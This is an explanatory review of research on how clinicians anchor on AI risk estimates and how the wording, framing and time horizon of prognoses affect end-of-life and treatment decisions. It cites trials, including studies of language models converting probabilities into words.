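*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people move about 30% of the way toward advice on average, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with the help of AI moved an average of 54% of the way. The paper also cites moving roughly halfway as the rational response to well-meant advice that is independent of one's own view.

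That benchmark only works if the adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised. If the doctor's errors and the machine's are independent and average out to zero, the final estimate is most accurate when the machine's estimate gets a weight of D² ÷ (D² + M²), where D is the typical size of the doctor's errors and M that of the machine's. If both are typically off by 15 points, the best weight is 0.5. If the doctor is typically off by 20 points and the machine by 10, it is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8.

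A clinician can move far toward the machine's estimate without being biased, and moving only a little can be a mistake. The emergency doctors in MARS-ED, for example, almost never changed their plans in response to a score that was more accurate than they were. To detect bias, researchers have to include wrong advice and see whether people give it less weight. Suppose one doctor always moves halfway toward the estimate, and another moves 70% of the way toward good estimates and 10% toward bad ones. An experiment with only good estimates would make the second doctor look more suggestible, even though she is better at telling good estimates from bad.

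One patient's survival cannot show that a probability was wrong. Researchers therefore either make the advice wrong on purpose, for instance by training a model to be biased, or choose a task with a right answer that someone can count.

### Estimates of death and survival

The largest experiment on prognosis is the Perioperative ORACLE trial, reported in *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024). In the trial, 89 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists who supported operating theatres remotely reviewed the electronic records of 5,071 surgical patients. They predicted how likely each patient was to die within 30 days or to suffer acute kidney injury within seven. For a randomly chosen group of patients, they also saw predictions from machine-learning models. The researchers wanted to test whether seeing these predictions would make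 the clinicians more accurate, according to the *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*.

Clinicians agreed with the model more when they saw its predictions. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For death, agreement between clinicians and the model was 0.62 when clinicians worked alone and 0.75 when they saw the prediction. For kidney injury, it rose from 0.54 to 0.79.

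The model did not clearly make clinicians more accurate. For death, their AUROC was 0.793 with the model and 0.780 without it. Only 98 patients died, so the confidence interval for the difference is wide (−0.070 to 0.097), and either a useful gain or a modest loss is possible. For kidney injury, which 450 patients had, the AUROC was 0.734 with the model and 0.688 without it, a larger difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The clinicians' percentages could also have become better calibrated without changing the AUROC.

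*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a review, attributes the lack of improvement to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. That fits poorly with the agreement figures, because clinicians who stuck to their own predictions would not have agreed more with the model after seeing its output. More likely, the model had little to add. It used much the same record as the clinicians, and their predictions agreed fairly well with its output even when they couldn't see it. If the model was also about as good as the clinicians at using that record, moving toward its estimate would change their predictions without making them more accurate.

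Even harmless movement of this kind can mislead colleagues, who may mistake the doctor's estimate for an independent opinion. Say a doctor would have put the risk at 40%, sees the machine's 80% and reports 60%. A colleague then averages the doctor's 60% with the machine's 80% and gets 70%. The machine's estimate now has three-quarters of the weight, although the doctor and the colleague each believe they gave the two estimates equal weight.

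The trial registered as *Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians* (2024) tests whether intensive care clinicians predict one-year mortality more accurately when they receive a patient's ProVent-14 score. The score uses measurements from the patient's fourteenth day on a ventilator to predict the risk of death within a year. There are no results yet, and PlainTrial lists the study as still recruiting toward a target of 238 participants, with completion expected in June 2027. The trial is worth waiting for because families and doctors consider stopping treatment for patients like these, but its stated purpose does not include testing what clinicians do with a score that is wrong.

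In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), clinicians judged whether patients with advanced cancer were about to die. They gave more weight to advice from a prognostic algorithm than to advice from a clinician of another profession. That is reasonable if the algorithm forecasts better. But palliative care teams often rely on doctors and nurses pooling what they have noticed, and doctors who favor the algorithm could discount a nurse's observations even when those observations are the better evidence.

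Two further studies used invented patients. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, 51 oncologists read three descriptions of people with advanced lung cancer and estimated how long each would live, then answered again after seeing a hypothetical machine estimate. Their first answers were accurate 54.9% of the time, and seeing the machine estimate raised accuracy by 20.9%. Because invented patients have no real survival times, the study counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with an existing index of lung cancer prognosis. If the machine estimate also agreed with that index, any move toward it would have counted as an improvement, and the gain would mostly show that oncologists move toward a machine's estimate when they see one.

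Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed doctors machine predictions that contradicted other evidence. They gave 32 doctors 12 versions of a patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and asked them to choose between two treatments, "red" and "blue". The doctors first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, in which patients on red went longer before their cancer progressed. They then saw a simulated model's survival predictions for that patient.

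When the model predicted no benefit from red, most of the 32 doctors switched to blue. In one version of the case 21 switched, and in another, where the model also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 did. Hussain and colleagues take this as a sign of automation bias. That goes too far for these two cases, because the model's prediction differed from the trial result but nothing showed it was wrong. The trial result is an average, and both patients had high-risk genetics, so they may well do worse than average. It is more worrying that the doctors switched before they were told how the model had been trained or checked.

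### When the advice is wrong

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The study was about drug doses, not prognosis. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluid and a drug to support blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system and could revise their doses. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six dangerous, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

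The doctors also said whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues' headline figure is that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe advice, but this includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior opinion. Counting only the recommendations doctors would have stopped themselves, about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague caught them.

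The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Doctors could recognize that a recommendation was dangerous, refuse to let a machine carry it out, and still let it affect their own prescription. On average, they changed the dose of the blood pressure drug by 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice, but for fluid the change was smaller after unsafe advice. The doctors who changed their prescriptions most after unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring.

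Something similar could happen with a prognosis. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 55% risk of death might dismiss a machine's estimate of 95% as absurd but still raise her own to 70%, sincerely believing that she hadn't followed the machine.

Clinicians would probably catch wrong prognoses less often than the doctors in Festor and colleagues' study caught wrong doses. The study used extreme doses that other specialists had agreed were inappropriate. The researchers told the doctors that nobody had tested the system prospectively, put them under no time pressure and asked directly whether they would stop it. Doctors can miss far more errors when the errors are less obvious. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed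 with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. A wrong risk of death is more like the skin problem than the extreme dose. For a patient with three failing organs, a 60% and a 90% risk are both believable, so a clinician can't tell from the number alone which is wrong.

#### Anchoring without automation bias

An experienced clinician can move toward a wrong estimate and still make the right decision. Rosbach and colleagues separated the effect on estimates from the effect on decisions in a diagnostic task, in which 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with a real AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

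The researchers measured anchoring by fitting an equation that predicted each expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so raising the AI's estimate by 10 points would have raised the final estimate by about 4.4 points. The AI's coefficient was 0.48 for images with a 10-second countdown and 0.41 for those without one. The experts gave less weight to inaccurate AI predictions but still moved toward them.

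To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues set the cutoff between right and wrong answers at 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert first estimates 32%, and the AI estimates 16%. If the expert then settles on 27%, she has anchored on the AI's wrong estimate but would still send the sample for the right test. If she settles on 22%, the AI's estimate has led her to change a right answer to a wrong one.

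The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7%, meaning that experts went from a right judgment to a wrong one after incorrect AI advice in 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI. The 560 include images where the AI was right and others where the expert had been wrong to begin with, so the rate must be higher among judgments where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. However, some of the 38 changes may not be due to the AI, because people who estimate the same image two weeks apart sometimes cross a threshold for no particular reason, and nobody repeated the task without the AI for comparison.

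The AI reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time. Yet of the 67 times an expert followed it across the 25% line, 38 made the answer wrong and 29 made it right. A tool can improve estimates on average while doing more harm than good near the point where the decision changes. Hospitals that evaluate a prognostic tool by its average effect could miss this.

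#### Flawed advice from language models

The randomized evidence on chatbots also comes from diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

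Graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors offered sound advice averaged 84.9% and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so.

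The 14 points are an average over all six patients, though the advice contained errors for only three. If those errors did not affect performance on the other three cases, the loss where the advice was wrong was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Better models make fewer mistakes, which helps patients but gives doctors less practice at catching the ones that remain.

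Doctors who trust AI less may be just as likely to follow its mistakes. In an experiment described in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave these patients more doses, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. They also judged the drug more effective in these patients. So the mistake affected how the doctors interpreted the results of their treatment, which might otherwise have shown them that the AI was wrong.

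### The experiment that is missing

The most important gap in the evidence is that no experiment appears to have given clinicians a wrong mortality estimate and measured whether it changed their decision to stop life-sustaining treatment. The experiments with wrong advice concern diagnosis or drug treatment. The experiments on prognosis used either real models, whose errors the researchers did not isolate, or invented predictions with no true answer to compare them with.

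The closest decision to end-of-life care in this literature is admission to intensive care. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 anaesthesiologists and intensive care doctors in Vienna judged which of 59 critically ill ward patients to admit, with two AI systems available to help. But triage is fast, and the doctor decides more or less alone. The decision to withdraw a ventilator usually takes days and involves nurses, consultants and the family, any of whom might object to a number that doesn't fit the patient. This is the best reason to hope that wrong estimates do less damage in such decisions than the diagnostic experiments suggest.

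Colleagues may not reliably correct the machine's mistake, because if the whole team has already seen its estimate, they may all be leaning toward it. In Festor and colleagues' mock ward, the researcher playing the nurse argued for unsafe advice that doctors had been asked to assess. This changed the decision in only 5% of cases, but the two doctors who went from stopping the advice to accepting it were both junior.

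Researchers could run the missing experiment with written cases, which would put no patient at risk. One case could describe a ventilated patient with a severe brain injury who is unresponsive largely because of sedation. Intensive care doctors would record a risk of death and recommend continuing treatment, agreeing a time-limited trial, or withdrawing treatment. Some would then see a sound estimate, some would see a faulty one that scored the patient as unresponsive without accounting for sedation, and the rest would reconsider the case without an estimate. Researchers would compare how many doctors in each group changed their recommendation to withdrawal.

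### Proposed remedies

#### Explanations

Wiens and Sjoding (2023) note that recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a protection against model errors, although nobody had established that they work. The idea is that a doctor who can see why a system reached an estimate should be able to notice when the reasons are bad.

The main test is *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

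A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Systematically biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not restore it, even though they showed clinicians which parts of the image had driven the prediction. For the biased models, these were sometimes plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes.

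Results from intensive care are similar. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 doctors to prescribe for a series of patients, sometimes with an AI recommendation, sometimes with a recommendation and an explanation showing which patient data had most influenced it, and sometimes with other doctors' doses. The AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice.

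Part of the reason may be that doctors don't look much beyond the recommendation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors in the mock ward looked. The doctors fixated on the AI screen about 37% more often when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. There was no clear increase for any of the four explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors did not look more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice either. They seem to have only compared the recommendation with what they already believed.

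Explanations also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI plus an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

Showing doctors which inputs contributed most to a prognosis may still help. If a screen shows that "no response to voice" accounts for much of a 92% risk, a doctor who knows the patient is sedated can tell which input to distrust. This is easier than spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. The *JAMA* result is a good reason to test such explanations before relying on them.

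Telling doctors about the model as a whole has had mixed results. Hussain and colleagues waited until doctors had chosen a treatment, then told them whether the model's training data included patients like theirs. In one case where it did not, 23 of the 32 doctors had switched to the blue treatment because of the model, and only three changed their choice after the warning, although their confidence fell. In a similar case where the model also predicted worse side effects from blue, nine changed. The warning lowered confidence more reliably than it changed decisions. Most doctors could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about. Because the doctors had already chosen when they got the warning, it would be worth testing whether it has more effect when it comes before the prediction.

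#### Training

Every doctor in the chatbot trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, yet the flawed advice still lowered their scores. The training may have prevented an even larger drop, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison.

Clinical experience does not reliably make clinicians less likely to follow the AI. In the pathology study, experts with more than 15 years' experience relied on the AI somewhat less than those with under five. Nagendran and colleagues found no meaningful link between experience and following AI advice on doses. In the mock ward, senior doctors stopped unsafe recommendations only slightly more often than juniors (83% against 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance), though juniors were far more likely to ask for a second opinion.

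A doctor who learns in a general course that chatbots make mistakes still does not know which of six answers contains one. Festor and colleagues recommend teaching staff about the particular system they will use, including which patients it suits and where it fails. For a prognostic model, clinicians might review past cases in which it was badly wrong, so that they learn to recognize such errors. This seems more promising than a lecture on automation bias, but none of these studies tested it.

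#### Forced reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think through a problem before they can use a machine's answer. Hussain and colleagues mention it as a proposed way to reduce over-reliance. For example, a hospital might ask the doctor to write down one fact that would make the estimate too high, or to confirm that the patient's recorded level of consciousness was not due to sedation.

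This remedy seems worth trying because the eye-tracking results showed that doctors did not go back to the patient's data on their own, but those results are not evidence that it works. PONDER-ICU showed that requiring clinicians to give a reason can change care, and that how care changes depends on what they are asked to explain. Requiring doctors to explain only why the estimate might be too pessimistic would push them toward treatment. Reflection also takes time, and the pathologists relied more on the AI when they had less time. Busy clinicians could learn to fill in a reason as quickly as they click through any other alert.

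#### Recording one's own estimate first

The simplest proposal is to hide the machine's estimate until the clinician has entered one. Many of the experiments above did this, because calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, and clinicians still moved toward the machine's number. Entering an estimate first may therefore weaken anchoring, but it does not eliminate it. None of these studies tested the effect by randomly assigning clinicians to enter their own estimate before or after seeing the machine's.

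Committing to an answer first may also have a drawback, because people can then defend that answer even when the machine is right. This may have happened in MARS-ED.

The better reason for clinicians to record their own estimate first is that it preserves what they thought before they saw the machine's, whether or not it helps them resist the machine. If the doctor estimated 40% and the machine 80%, the team can see both numbers instead of only a final 60% whose origin is unclear. A large gap is a reason to check the inputs and to ask another doctor, ideally one who has seen neither number and so can give an independent answer. In the mock ward, doctors wanted a second opinion for 40% of patients before they saw any advice and for 57% after unsafe advice, so many already look for help when a disagreement troubles them.

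## Does the wording of an estimate change the decision?

Someone has to choose the words in which an estimate appears, and the choice can matter even when the estimate is right. Suppose that of 100 hospital patients who resemble a particular man, 30 will be alive in six months. His chart could show any of these:

- "70% risk of death within six months"
- "30% chance of being alive in six months"
- "Poor prognosis compared with the rest of your patients"
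- "May benefit from palliative care"

A doctor who reads that a patient has a "70% risk of death" will probably think about how he might die and what treatment could prevent it. "30% chance of being alive" is the same estimate, but it draws her attention to the survivors and what might make him one of them. If she reads that his prognosis is "poor compared with the rest of your patients", she can conclude that he should be among the first to have a goals-of-care conversation, but not how long he has, because in a clinic full of fairly healthy people the patient with the worst prognosis may still have years to live. "May benefit from palliative care" suggests an action but gives her no probability to compare with her own, and she might infer that he is dying or only that he has symptoms worth treating.

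These are guesses about how people read, but researchers have tested several of them.

### Absolute or relative

An absolute estimate gives a probability or a length of time, while a relative estimate compares the patient with others. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* tested both on 51 oncologists. The estimate was a single sentence attributed to a predictive algorithm. Before and after reading it, the oncologists said whether they would recommend palliative care and advance care planning.

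The absolute version of the sentence gave one woman's life expectancy as 18 to 24 months. A relative version read, "in comparison to your entire panel, he has a poor prognosis", where the panel meant all the patients in that doctor's care. Another version combined the two. Every oncologist saw each version once, and the researchers randomized which patient it was paired with.

| What the algorithm's sentence gave | Accurate estimates | Change from 54.9% at baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
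|---|---|---|
| Relative estimate only | 56.8% | 2.0 (−11.1 to 15.0) |
| Absolute estimate only | 82.3% | 27.4 (16.8 to 38.1) |
| Both | 88.2% | 33.4 (23.9 to 42.8) |

The gains look large partly because the researchers centred the algorithm's range on the same survival time they used to score accuracy. For the woman whose range was 18 to 24 months, that time was 21 months, and any answer within 33% of it, or about 14 to 28 months, counted as accurate. An oncologist who repeated any number in the algorithm's range would therefore score as accurate, so the 27-point gain partly reflects how readily oncologists took the advice.

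The scoring also put relative estimates at a disadvantage. A comparison with other patients is meant to help a doctor choose whom to see first, but nobody asked the oncologists to do that. To turn "poor" into months, they needed to know how long their other patients usually live, and only 20 of the 51 saw mainly patients with chest cancers. The relative estimate was also the only one without a number, so the experiment can't show whether the problem was the comparison itself or the word "poor". "Worse than 90 of every 100 of your patients" might have worked better.

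The oncologists' recommendations hardly changed under any wording. Before seeing the algorithm's estimate, they recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Afterwards, they changed about two of 153 recommendations on planning and one on palliative care.

The estimate had little room to change the oncologists' recommendations. For the patient with the shortest life expectancy, 98% already recommended planning and 94% already recommended palliative care. For the patient with the longest, only 65% recommended planning and 43% palliative care. Guidelines favor both steps for all such patients, but learning that someone probably has about three years to live is unlikely to make an oncologist start recommending palliative care. The oncologists had also answered the same questions moments earlier and may have wanted to be consistent. Wording clearly affected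 the survival times they wrote down, but the experiment was a weak test of whether it affects care.

### Survival or death

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) describe the classic experiment on framing. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants saw each treatment's results as the probability of living, and others saw them as the probability of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures were for living. Surgery carries an immediate risk of death, which is easier to overlook when the figures describe survival.

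Later work also suggests that medical training gives little protection against framing. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a postal survey of every doctor in Geneva and 1,121 recent hospital patients. Respondents judged an invented trial of a new drug. Some read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, while others read the corresponding death rates, 4% and 6%. The same result can also be presented as a one-third reduction in deaths. Framing biased doctors and patients to a similar degree.

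These experiments concern the choice or value of a treatment. The evidence on decisions about starting life support comes from members of the public. *Factors influencing the care provided for periviable babies in Australia* describes a study in which volunteers considered a baby about to be born at 23 weeks. Those who read a positively framed message were significantly more likely to favor resuscitation. According to the trial record on the registry site Veeva, the positive version gave the chances of survival and of avoiding severe disability, while the negative one gave the chances of death and of severe disability. The study therefore reframed two outcomes at once. None of these experiments tested whether clinicians are more willing to withdraw a ventilator when a screen shows 90% mortality instead of 10% survival.

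Framing may affect choices more than beliefs. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, participants estimated a critically ill patient's chance of either surviving or dying in hospital. Senior intensive care doctors had an AUROC of 0.85 when asked about survival and 0.79 when asked about death, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surrogates scored 0.69 for survival but only 0.56 for death, which was no better than guessing. If doctors rank patients about equally well either way, any effect of framing on their decisions probably comes from how they weigh the risk, not from misunderstanding it.

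#### Why a frame can work as advice

Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, argues that responding to a frame is often sensible. A patient who hears that 90% of people are alive five years after heart surgery still doesn't know how many would be alive without it, so she may reasonably take the doctor's choice of words as a hint. In experiments he cites, 80–94% of participants chose the survival frame when the alternative to the treatment had lower survival, and fewer chose it when the alternative had higher survival. A listener who treats "90% survive" as a mild recommendation will therefore often be right about what the speaker thinks.

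This defence works less well for software. A developer usually chooses one wording for every patient, perhaps because the model happened to output a risk of death. The wording then carries no information about the individual patient, but a clinician who is used to picking up hints from colleagues may still read one into it.

#### Showing both

Gigerenzer proposes giving both figures, such as "90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead", and cites studies in which framing effects tended to disappear when people had full information. Those studies are general research on risky choices, but the Geneva survey included doctors and also supported giving full information, which there meant survival, mortality and the relative reduction in deaths. However, the drug in the survey was invented, so there was no independently correct answer, and the conclusion depends on treating full information as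 the benchmark.

*Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports a more direct test, in which some participants saw survival probabilities, some saw mortality probabilities and some saw both. People who saw only survival and people who saw both were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality. A figure like "10% die" may distort judgment when it stands alone, and adding the survival figure may correct it. Or people who see both figures may attend mainly to the hopeful one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows how many people ought to have chosen surgery.

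Hospitals should still show both the survival and death figures. This adds only a few words, and the developer doesn't have to choose one frame for thousands of decisions they will never see. But hospitals shouldn't assume that the result is neutral, since one figure has to come first. Clinicians might be somewhat more willing to continue treatment if a hospital replaces "70% risk of death" with "70 of 100 patients like this die within six months and 30 live."

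### Words or numbers

A chart could also avoid percentages altogether and describe survival as "unlikely". Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how patients and other laypeople read such words in medical contexts. These are some of the pooled averages, with the most extreme individual answers:

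| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest individual readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0–85% |
| Probable | 70% | 20–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20–100% |

The extremes come from only four studies, and a single unusual answer can set an extreme, so most people's interpretations must be closer together. But the averages also differed between samples. "Unlikely" averaged 13% in one and 27% in another, and the averages for "possible" ranged from 37% to 62%.

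Clinicians use words like "unlikely" more than most people do, but they may still interpret them differently from one another. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews that found people fairly consistent in their own use of a word but very different from each other, although some research disputes that individuals are consistent. Interpretation also depends on context, including how common people think the event is. A nurse who takes "survival is unlikely" to mean 5% and a doctor who takes it to mean 30% can both agree with the statement and leave the meeting with different plans.

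The meaning of "poor" or "good" depends even more on what the speaker is comparing the prognosis with. In the lung cancer experiment, the woman whose prognosis the algorithm classed as "good" had a life expectancy of 30 to 40 months. That is good for advanced lung cancer, but a surgeon who read "good" in a referral might expect her to live for decades.

#### Fixed definitions

An obvious remedy is to define each word, as several organizations have done, but their definitions differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 60–90% to NATO. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of presenting such definitions to 924 people. Readers followed the official meanings less closely for negative words such as "unlikely", which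 an advisor tends to need when giving a discouraging prognosis.

Specialists didn't follow definitions well either. Wood, Di Stefano and colleagues (2021), in *Individualised decision making*, surveyed 336 British professionals who care for newborns about a national framework for extremely early births. The framework defines the risk of death or severe disability as "moderate" below 50%, "high" from 50% to 90%, and "extremely high" above that. Nearly all the respondents had read it, and the survey included its charts. Yet when respondents called a baby's risk moderate, their separate numerical estimates mostly implied a risk between 45% and 80%.

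Colleagues who used the same word could also disagree about survival without knowing it. Most respondents chose "high risk" for a boy expected at 22 weeks and 6 days with several factors in his favor, but the middle half of their survival estimates ran from 20% to 50%. Across the survey's five cases, the estimates ran from 5% to 90%.

#### Language models as translators

A chatbot may add another step by turning a probability into a word, which a clinician then turns back into a probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers from 0 to 100 that 19 language models gave for eleven expressions of probability with a summary of 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for most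 of the others. "Possible", for example, averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

The values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, a difference of about 11 points. According to Petridis and colleagues, if a chatbot writes that recovery is unlikely, the clinician will tend to imagine a lower chance than the model's value for the word. If it writes that death is unlikely, the same mismatch makes the patient seem safer than the model's value implies. A shift of five or six points per word is small compared with the differences between people, but it is always in the same direction, so consulting more colleagues won't average it out.

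Some models were also inconsistent when converting between numbers and words. The researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Developers have since released stronger models than any in this test, but a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers could still have this problem.

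Belem and colleagues showed in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) that language models assign a higher probability to the same expression of uncertainty when they already treat the statement as true, and that this effect is much larger than in people. Suppose a consultant notices something unusual about a patient whose condition usually improves, and writes that recovery is "unlikely". A chatbot that summarizes her note as a percentage could move the figure towards the usual outcome, so that it no longer reflects what she noticed.

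Software should report a tested model's number unchanged. If a chatbot generates its own estimate without such a model, neither a percentage nor a verbal description is safe. ChatGPT's percentages for patients with bleeding in the brain were badly calibrated, and replacing a bad percentage with "unlikely" would only make the error harder to measure.

### Thirty days or a year

The period an estimate covers can change how a patient's prognosis appears even more than whether the estimate is given as a chance of survival or a risk of death. Suppose two women each have a 10% risk of dying in the next month. One has a severe infection. If she survives the month, her risk falls to 1% a month, so her chance of living a year is 0.9 × 0.99¹¹, or about 81%. The other has advanced heart failure and her risk stays at 10% a month, so her chance is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

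If a screen shows only 30-day mortality, the patients look identical, and their doctor might miss that one of them needs to talk about the coming year. Showing only one-year mortality could also mislead the doctor. If the woman with heart failure arrives with a problem that a few days of intensive care would fix, her 72% risk of dying within a year could make her seem a poor candidate for it. Her doctor can't work out one figure from the other without knowing how the risk changes over time.

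McNeil and colleagues also found that choices depend on how a treatment's results over time are summarized. More people chose surgery when they saw life expectancy than when they saw the cumulative probability of being alive or dead at various points. Life expectancy averages deaths soon after the operation with the extra years that other patients gain, which hides the early deaths. Physicians responded in the same way as students and patients.

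Patients also need different information as they become more ill. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* argues that when cancer first becomes incurable, how the patient's abilities may decline can matter as much as life expectancy. Close to death, the time left matters more, because people have arrangements to make and relatives who want to be there. A fixed one-year mortality score would be a poor fit for both conversations.

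Researchers do not seem to have tested whether clinicians make different decisions when the same machine estimate is given over different periods. For now, the sensible rule is to match the period to the decision. Someone considering a short course of intensive care should see the chance of survival over the weeks it might affect, and someone planning care for the coming year should see the chance of surviving that year. The period should always appear in the same sentence as the percentage. A "70% risk of death" without a period is close to meaningless, since everyone eventually dies.

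### Survival, or survival in what condition

Suppose that of 100 patients, 60 die, 20 survive with severe disability and 20 recover well. A model could correctly report a 40% chance of survival, a 20% chance of survival without severe disability, or an 80% risk of death or severe disability. The same clinician may feel that treatment is worth trying after seeing "40%" but already be thinking about comfort care after seeing "80%".

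The British framework for extremely early births adds the risk of death to the risk of surviving with severe disability. A baby with a 75% risk of death and a 5% risk of surviving with severe disability therefore falls into the same category as one with risks of 30% and 50%. The combined figure also counts the two outcomes as equally bad. *Values and Preferences of Preterm Infants' Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that physicians overall rated survival with severe disability as worse than death, while parents generally put survival first. The evidence was of very low certainty, and views varied widely within each group. Still, it is a reason to present the two risks separately, because families may weigh death against severe disability differently from their doctors.

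Even asking doctors to think about a patient's future functioning can affect what they say they would do. *A scenario-based, randomized trial of patient values and functional prognosis* (Turnbull and colleagues, 2014) gave 630 American intensive care doctors ten versions of a case in which an invented patient, Mrs. X, was on a ventilator, and asked whether they would raise the possibility of withdrawing life support with her family. The control group read that Mrs. X did not want life support without a reasonable chance of living independently. A second group read that she wanted it whatever her future abilities. A third group read the control version but also had to record how well they expected her to be functioning in three months.

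Recording that prognosis made doctors 49% more likely to say they would discuss withdrawal (confidence interval 20% to 85%). Mrs. X's wishes had no detectable effect. According to GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, the proportion of doctors who would probably or definitely discuss withdrawal rose with her predicted mortality, from about 4% in the mildest scenario to 70–75% in the most severe. Recording function mattered in the middle scenarios, where she might well survive but need daily help, but made no significant difference in the two mildest or the two most severe.

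One explanation is that people give more weight to whatever they have just had to think about. In the version where Mrs. X valued independence, that was an improvement because it directed doctors to the outcome she cared about. But no group both recorded her function and read that she wanted life support regardless, so the trial can't show whether the question made doctors more responsive to a patient's wishes or just more willing to suggest stopping treatment. The second possibility is a real concern because her wishes had so little effect on their answers.

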